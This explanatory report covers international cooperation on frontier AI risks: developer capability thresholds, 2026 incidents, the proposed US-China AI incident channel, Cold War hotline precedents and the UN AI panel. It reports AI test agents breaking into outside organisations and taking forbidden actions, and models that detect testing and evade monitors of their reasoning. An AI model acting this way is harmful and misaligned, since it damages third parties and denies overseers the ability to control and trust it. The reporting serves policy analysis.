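# International cooperation on AI risks that have passed critical thresholds: proposals, precedents and obstacles

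## Which thresholds have been passed, and the problem of acting together

International cooperation on AI risk consists of the agreements, institutions and working contacts that governments and companies in different countries use to try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. Several have written down capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop.

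In 2025 and 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their models had reached such levels, or might have. During 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into the systems of outside organisations. Governments, United Nations bodies, researchers and the companies themselves have proposed remedies, from a hotline for AI incidents to a treaty that would halt the most advanced development. The value of these proposals depends on what has happened, and people mean different things when they say that AI has passed a critical threshold.

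### Three meanings of a passed threshold

When people say that AI has passed a critical threshold, they sometimes mean that a developer has announced that a model meets a level in its own policy (a declared threshold). Sometimes they mean that AI has crossed a line that outsiders proposed, such as one of the red lines (uses or behaviours that an agreement would forbid outright) that some scientists and campaigners want states to adopt. Sometimes they mean that harm has occurred.

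None of these implies the others. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and caused limited harm. OpenAI did not rate any model at the top level of its cybersecurity scale until 1 September, when it gave that rating to Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra had no part in the break-in, so the harm came from a model below the top level. Astra, by contrast, had both the ability and the rating, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later with additional protections. A treaty clause that begins "once a model passes a threshold" would have to specify which of these events triggers it.

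### Where the written thresholds came from

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both pair levels of AI capability with protective measures. Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit, where the British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, and others had joined by February 2025. According to a summary of the government's release on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, to assess risks before and during deployment, to define thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not to develop or deploy models that exceed those thresholds.

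That last promise restrains developers less than it seems to, because the threshold is a level of risk, and risk depends on safeguards as well as on ability. A developer can report that a model has a dangerous ability, add protections, conclude that the remaining risk is tolerable and release the model without breaking the promise. OpenAI did roughly this in September 2026. The company that judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable is also the one that wants to sell the model.

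Governments made a parallel promise at Seoul. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the British government's release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They would also agree on when a model's abilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate mitigations, for example by helping people build biological and chemical weapons. Two and a half years later, OpenAI and Anthropic each still graded their models on their own scale.

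### What OpenAI and Anthropic have declared

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each field of danger. Anthropic uses several thresholds. Two of them cover chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, CB-2 help with novel ones. Another concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The main declarations between July 2025 and November 2026 are these:

- 17 July 2025. OpenAI, in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), treated the model behind ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.
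- 5 February 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, its first model at that level and again a precaution, as it explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).
- 7 August 2026. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, then still in development, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
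- 1 September 2026. OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level in cybersecurity. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with a summary of the risks in *Safety overview* (2026).
- September 2026. Anthropic, in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, put the models at CB-1 but not at CB-2.
- 10 November 2026. Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, a finding it based on models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing.
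- 17 November 2026. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It rated two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement.

The Critical cyber rating is the most specific of these. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only the goal. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a standard test of exploit-writing, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the problems in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and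 a hardened operating system, and the model found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

Eleven weeks later, a cheaper model had also reached the level. Sol, the version OpenAI sells for everyday work, is a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recent browser flaws, Sol took control of the target in 50.5% of attempts, compared with 53.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 31.5% for September's GPT-6 Astra. The article also reports limits to these "Critical" capabilities. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the new models found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but none of them broke a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

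OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally released* model at that self-improvement level, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This wording leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had not declared a model Critical in biology or self-improvement, and Anthropic had not declared CB-2 reached. It is harder to say whether any developer has reached a comparable level. Google, for example, issued a safety report with Gemini 4 Argon that Mowshowitz called robust in *AI #190*, but it grades its models on a different scale from OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

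### The break-ins of 2026

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were the likely culprits, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, when they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. If the two companies had been in rival countries, a wrong guess about who was behind the attack could have been dangerous in the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's finding.

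Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three of the company's models had breached three real organisations during faulty test set-ups dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic cited "recent incident disclosures" about model behaviour in cyber tests as a reason for greater uncertainty in its own risk assessment. Google and Meta have also reported problems since July. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), which draws on the news agency AFP, reports that models under test at OpenAI, Google and Meta took steps their makers had not foreseen or had forbidden, and that some reached the internet and entered outside sites.

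Dima adds that none of this has had major consequences so far. The incidents are evidence that agents can get out of a test and into somebody else's computers, and that their developers may take days or months to notice or to tell anyone. Since they are not evidence of mass harm, a proposal based on that danger has to rely on extrapolation.

### How far to trust the declarations

Developers write the thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the results, so they may report too little. Some ratings, however, go further than the evidence. OpenAI assigned the High ratings of July 2025 and February 2026 as a precaution because it could not show that the models fell below the threshold. Those ratings do not establish that the models were dangerous.

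Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research shows how hard it is to judge whether a threshold has been passed, even with good data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, it reported that its models had not reached the threshold.

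From 12 August to 29 October, METR checked Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated R&D, with access to internal data and staff. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The estimates are too uncertain to settle whether AI has passed the threshold of doubling the pace of progress. On the index that Anthropic uses, progress since October 2025 had run 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that figure too. If that figure is right, AI raised the pace to roughly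 1.7 times the old one (80% of the extra 0.9, added to 1), which is short of a doubling. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.6. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025.

On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". But in the amended prospectus it filed on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the card's finding on biological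 weapons but rejects its finding on research. He argues that, after METR's estimate, Anthropic cannot claim with confidence that the model falls short. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom he quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered the threshold already crossed.

A developer can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold once described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 of the company's policy instead describes a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but the new wording looks harder to meet. The policy also does not tie the threshold to a test score. In Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would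 have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for its predecessor, Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that these results fall short of CB-2 but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what number would have met it.

The tests themselves may also be getting less reliable. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built decoy tests to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems when its task was too hard. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. At face value this is very encouraging, but a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only in tests. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of when it is being tested, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of this awareness and is better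 at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

Some leaders accept much of this and still see no case for slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump vowed the same month never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026), and his administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. This disagreement is mostly about the remedy and does not make the Critical cyber rating wrong.

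That rating seems the best-supported part of the premise, because it rests on working attacks against real software and because less capable agents had already broken into real companies. Models are close to the research threshold by any estimate, and whether they have crossed it is a matter of judgement. Developers gave the biology ratings because they can no longer rule out that their models could help someone build a weapon, not because the models have been shown to do so.

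### Why one country cannot settle it alone

A government that believed all of these ratings and regulated its own developers strictly would still be exposed to harm from abroad. Software moves easily across borders, a model in one country can attack computers in another, and a criminal abroad can buy or steal a domestic company's model. The harm falls on people who had no say in the decision to build or release a model.

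Restraint has the opposite pattern, because the party that holds back bears the burden while everyone benefits. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic decided to add six weeks of safety work to each new model. Dima reports that the company puts its lead over the large Chinese developers at six to 12 months, so a single delay equals about a tenth to a quarter of that lead. A rival that doesn't delay gains ground and still benefits from any safety that Anthropic's caution produces. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it. If every party declines to delay for this reason, they may all go faster than any of them would choose if they decided together.

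Agreements are the usual answer, and they take two legal forms. Binding law, such as a treaty that states have ratified, creates duties under international law. Soft law consists of declarations and pledges that nobody is legally bound to keep. Soft law is quick, and companies can sign it directly, as Chinese, Emirati and American firms did with a single document at Seoul. Its early record on AI is mixed at best. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit of 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, three of the four had not given the promised access to the British AI safety institute, the government body that tests advanced models. States can break treaties too, but doing so violates international law and may carry penalties.

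Either form works better with verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. METR's months at Anthropic were a trial of this under friendly conditions. The company invited the reviewers in and shared more than they had expected. But it then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders must largely take METR's word. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. His argument is reasonable, but it points to a serious problem for any agreement,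 because the facts that would prove restraint are often the facts that would help a competitor. The problem would be greater between governments that regard each other as military rivals.

Proposals for AI borrow from four kinds of international body. A scientific body pools evidence and reports what experts agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. It could tell governments whether a "Critical" rating means what the developer claims, though only as far as developers disclose their data. A standard-setting body writes common technical rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel, and could supply the shared thresholds that the 27 nations at Seoul set out to develop. An inspecting body checks compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it inspects nuclear material and facilities so that states cannot secretly use them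 for weapons. In a joint research body, countries do the work together, as European states do in particle physics at CERN. A joint body for AI would remove some of the reason to race, but the leading countries and companies would have to give up their lead.

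## The US–China channel for AI incidents

An incident channel is an agreed line that one government can use to warn or question another about a serious AI event. It is the least demanding form of cooperation available, because it requires no inspectors and no limit on what anyone builds. The United States and China agreed to create one in September 2026. Ten weeks later, neither government appeared to have published what counts as an incident or who would answer the line.

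### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held only one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. President Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first session took place just before Xi's state visit to Washington of 23 to 25 September.

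On the eve of the main talks, Trump played down the prospects, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claiming that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had focused on an incident channel in the preparatory meetings (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House announced the channel late on 25 September, and China confirmed it the next day.

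ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are nearly identical in substance. Both promise a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In the American version, the dialogue already exists and will meet again "by" November, whereas in the Chinese version, item seven of eight in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the sides "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue that will meet "in" November.

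They differ more over what to call the technology. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not only for AI that far exceeds human ability. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China kept "AI" in its own text, and its foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is mostly harmless, but neither term is defined, which might cause confusion if the agreement has to be interpreted quickly.

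Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to have the direct alert line and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned his audience to have no illusions about the countries' differences.

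Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", but it does not mention the channel. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no specific mechanism.

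### What the leaders said about weapons and guardrails

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks contained this understanding.

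Xi's public remark about human control fits Bessent's account, so there is no particular reason to think that Bessent made it up. But only an American official has stated the wording, so nobody can hold China to it. The wording is also vague. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid a drone that picks its own target, while a rule about "major military actions" might allow it. "Involved" could describe a commander who weighs each strike or one who approves several hundred in a minute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Seven weeks before Bessent spoke, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

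In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers much less than Bessent's version, but it is better documented, because both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by the end of November 2026 how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

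Trump's position is less clear. In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). At Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A day later, at the White House, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because the technology "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the price of "trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported.

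These statements are less contradictory than they look, because a president can reject rules written by many governments and still make a private bargain with one. If that is what Trump means, the two-country channel is about the only kind of international AI agreement his administration would currently sign, and its details matter more than its modest size suggests.

### What a working channel needs

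Suppose engineers at a Chinese power company find an AI agent in the network that controls their substations. It has collected passwords and is looking for more. Its traffic comes from rented servers in the United States. The agent belongs to an American developer that lost track of it during a test three days earlier, but nobody in China knows that.

A similar incident has already occurred between allies. In 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how Beijing or Washington, in a similar case, would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

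The channel first needs companies to have a duty to report AI incidents to their own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would have to require this before they could agree on anything else. Without such reports, Washington would have no information to send Beijing when an American company lost control of an AI agent. If Beijing later asked about the agent, American officials could truthfully say they knew nothing about it, but Beijing could not rely on that answer because they would say the same if they had sent the agent deliberately.

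Under existing laws, the information would not move fast enough. China's cybersecurity rules of 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious incident, so Beijing would hear from the power company almost at once. California's frontier AI law, also from 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. That report goes to a state office in Sacramento, and developers might not have to report an intrusion that had hurt nobody.

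If the developer does report promptly, an official has to decide whether the event meets the agreed definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An agreement limited to accidents would cover the agent in the power network, but the Chinese engineers who found it could not tell that it was an accident. Their government would therefore need the right to ask about any intrusion it suspects an AI agent of carrying out. Answers would be less reliable when the intrusion was real espionage, because neither government would disclose its own spying.

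This case would most likely fail the severity test. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the agent would not require notification, because it has not cut off the power. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, in which case Washington should have called on Friday night. This lower threshold would produce many more messages, and officials who receive a warning every day may stop reading them. But the higher threshold would delay the call until after serious harm had occurred. A sensible compromise would set a low threshold for a few kinds of target, such as power, hospitals and military networks, and a high one for everything else.

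Each government also needs an office to handle the messages. In the United States, this could be the State Department, the Treasury (whose secretary has led the talks), the government's AI testing institute or the White House cyber director. China could choose its foreign ministry, its internet regulator, its police or its armed forces. If the agreement names no office, a duty officer in Washington who has the facts about an incident will still have to work out whom to call, and whoever answers in Beijing may have no authority over the people planning a response. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Sisson adds that messages about incidents involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders.

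The last obstacle is secrecy. To show that the incident was an accident, the American side would want to share logs, the agent's assigned task and the way to shut it down. Those logs might reveal what the model can do and which software flaws it used. To get useful help, the Chinese side would have to describe the inside of its power network to the country most likely to attack it. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how it protects sensitive information. The two governments could at least agree in advance on a minimum message stating which addresses the agent is using, which company runs it and how to stop it. The recipient would promise not to use this information for any other purpose. Such a message would be weak evidence of innocence, but if sent promptly it would be far more convincing than a denial days later.

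### Three older agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union solved parts of this problem during the Cold War through confidence-building measures, which are meant to make each side's behaviour easier for the other to interpret without limiting its weapons.

The US–Soviet hotline was a response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled giving his urgent cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In a memorandum of 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter link for use in emergencies. Each promised to maintain its own end and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The memorandum did not define an emergency or require either side to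 send a message.

The Moscow–Washington hotline's best-known use came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders watching the aircraft might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. A message about an escaped AI agent would have the same purpose, but the president sending it would know only what the developer had told the government, whereas Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing.

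A good hotline also does not ensure that the messages sent over it are true. When President Carter used the US–Soviet hotline in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly called the answer false. The United States and Russia extended their crisis links to cyber incidents in 2013. Three years later, the Obama administration used the new arrangement to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny that it had interfered.

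The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 dealt with accidents between American and Soviet forces that encountered each other every week. Their warships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement has rules of conduct as well as a channel for sharing information. Ships must keep clear of the other side's formations and may not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at its vessels. The navies pass on information about collisions through their attachés, and officers meet every year to review what went wrong.

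This seems to have worked. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the agreement outlasted the collapse of détente. It did not prevent deliberate confrontation, and in February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right of passage. But when both navies wanted to avoid an accident, they agreed on what behaviour was dangerous and met regularly to discuss complaints. An AI version might require developers to disconnect dangerous tests from the internet, and technical staff from both countries could review escapes once a year.

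The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the closest precedent for reporting a runaway agent to other states. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. States adopted the convention that September. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident at its civilian or military nuclear facilities may send enough radioactive material across a border that it could affect safety there. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later the likely cause and course of the release. Every party names a contact point available around the clock, and a government can mark the information it sends as confidential. States need not report accidents with nuclear weapons but may do so voluntarily.

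On paper, the convention has almost everything that the AI channel lacks, but it leaves the state where the accident happened to judge its severity. Japan was reporting to the International Atomic Energy Agency within hours of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but leaving this judgement to the state has also caused trouble. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source. Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify, because the amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger people there.

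Foreign instruments revealed the radioactive releases of 1986 and 2017. An AI agent leaves no such trail for other countries to measure. It can route its traffic through several countries, and its developer may need days to recognise it, as OpenAI did in July. A government could therefore hide an AI accident more easily than a nuclear one, and an innocent government would have more trouble proving that it had nothing to hide.

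### Lines that nobody answered

All three agreements depend on the parties' willingness to use them, and the American experience with China has been poor. The two countries have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take their calls. In February 2023, just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotlines had sometimes rung in empty rooms.

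Regular talks have been little more reliable in a crisis. The two armed forces have consulted on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement, but the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

Beijing has treated military contact as a reward for good relations, and so has withdrawn it when relations are bad. This is partly pique, but there is also a strategic argument. Chinese officials and scholars have long objected that safety rules mainly reassure American forces operating near China's coast, and so might encourage them to take more risks. The objection carries less weight for AI, because a runaway agent threatens both countries and neither gains from misreading it. But if an agent were found in a Chinese power network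 during a dispute over Taiwan, the two countries would need to talk at a time when Beijing has usually stopped answering.

Relations were better in late 2026. The two armed forces held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). At the September summit, the two countries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It was still unfinished on 3 December, and this time the delay was at least partly American. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that progress had been slow amid differing views within the US administration.

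### A ceiling or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September result may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that neither wants to give anything away in such a race. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Days before Shenzhen, the United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips.

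Bessent's CNBC interview supports the pessimists. In the interview, which Frudd quotes at length, he described the military understanding but also claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He was wrong about the attacks, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. An official who believes that every such attack comes from Chinese models will be slow to accept a Chinese assurance or to suspect an American developer when Beijing calls.

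Others, including Sisson, think that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation, though Sisson does not look for breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Even McGuire accepts that dialogue can serve as a confidence-building measure and help each government understand the risks.

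The Cold War record does not show that limited agreements such as hotlines lead to arms control. The hotline memorandum preceded a treaty banning most nuclear tests by less than two months, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement came a day before the first treaty limits on strategic weapons. But diplomats had been negotiating the larger treaties separately for years, and the same easing of tensions probably produced both the limited agreements and the treaties.

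The naval agreement does support a narrower hope, that regular meetings between engineers could make an urgent message about an AI incident more believable. The officers who met every year learned what the other side's ships normally did and met the people they would have to complain to, though they did not come to trust the other government. Engineers who compared AI incidents twice a year could gain the same sort of knowledge while their governments went on competing.

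McGuire is probably right about the next year or two, but the channel is still worth finishing. Staffing an office and writing a page of definitions would take little effort compared with the damage a mistaken retaliation could do. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour so that a silence would mean a fault rather than a snub. Washington and Beijing could do the same, and it would be informative to see whether the tests continued through the next dispute over Taiwan. Trump and Xi will next have a chance to settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year.

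## The UN scientific panel and the proposed risk framework

The incident channel between the United States and China would carry no warnings to the other 191 members of the United Nations, most of which build no frontier models. The UN has tried to include them through two bodies that its General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres went further and asked states to draw up a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

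### Two bodies with narrow mandates

The idea for both bodies came from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024. The founding resolution passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told UN News (2025) that the two were "building blocks" of a new architecture.

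The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's size at 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends candidates, whom the Assembly appoints. Governments may nominate people, but no more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their judgement.

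Under the nationality limit, Americans and Chinese can together hold at most four of the 40 seats. According to the panel's figures, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the two countries account for about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

The panel reviews existing research and does not test models itself. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can warn governments that safeguards are failing but cannot tell them which law to pass. Neither body may deal with military AI. The resolution gives the panel no right to see a company's models or data.

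The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, and its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. The second meeting, in New York in May 2027, could go slightly further, because its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The Assembly can then decide whether to continue either body when it reviews them at the session that opens in September 2027.

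The Assembly gave them no new budget. UN staff support them "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages states, foundations and companies to contribute, as long as the UN publishes the donations. The panel could therefore end up relying on money from the AI developers whose claims it has to weigh. Publishing the donations helps, but a fixed budget from member states would have been safer.

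### What they have produced so far

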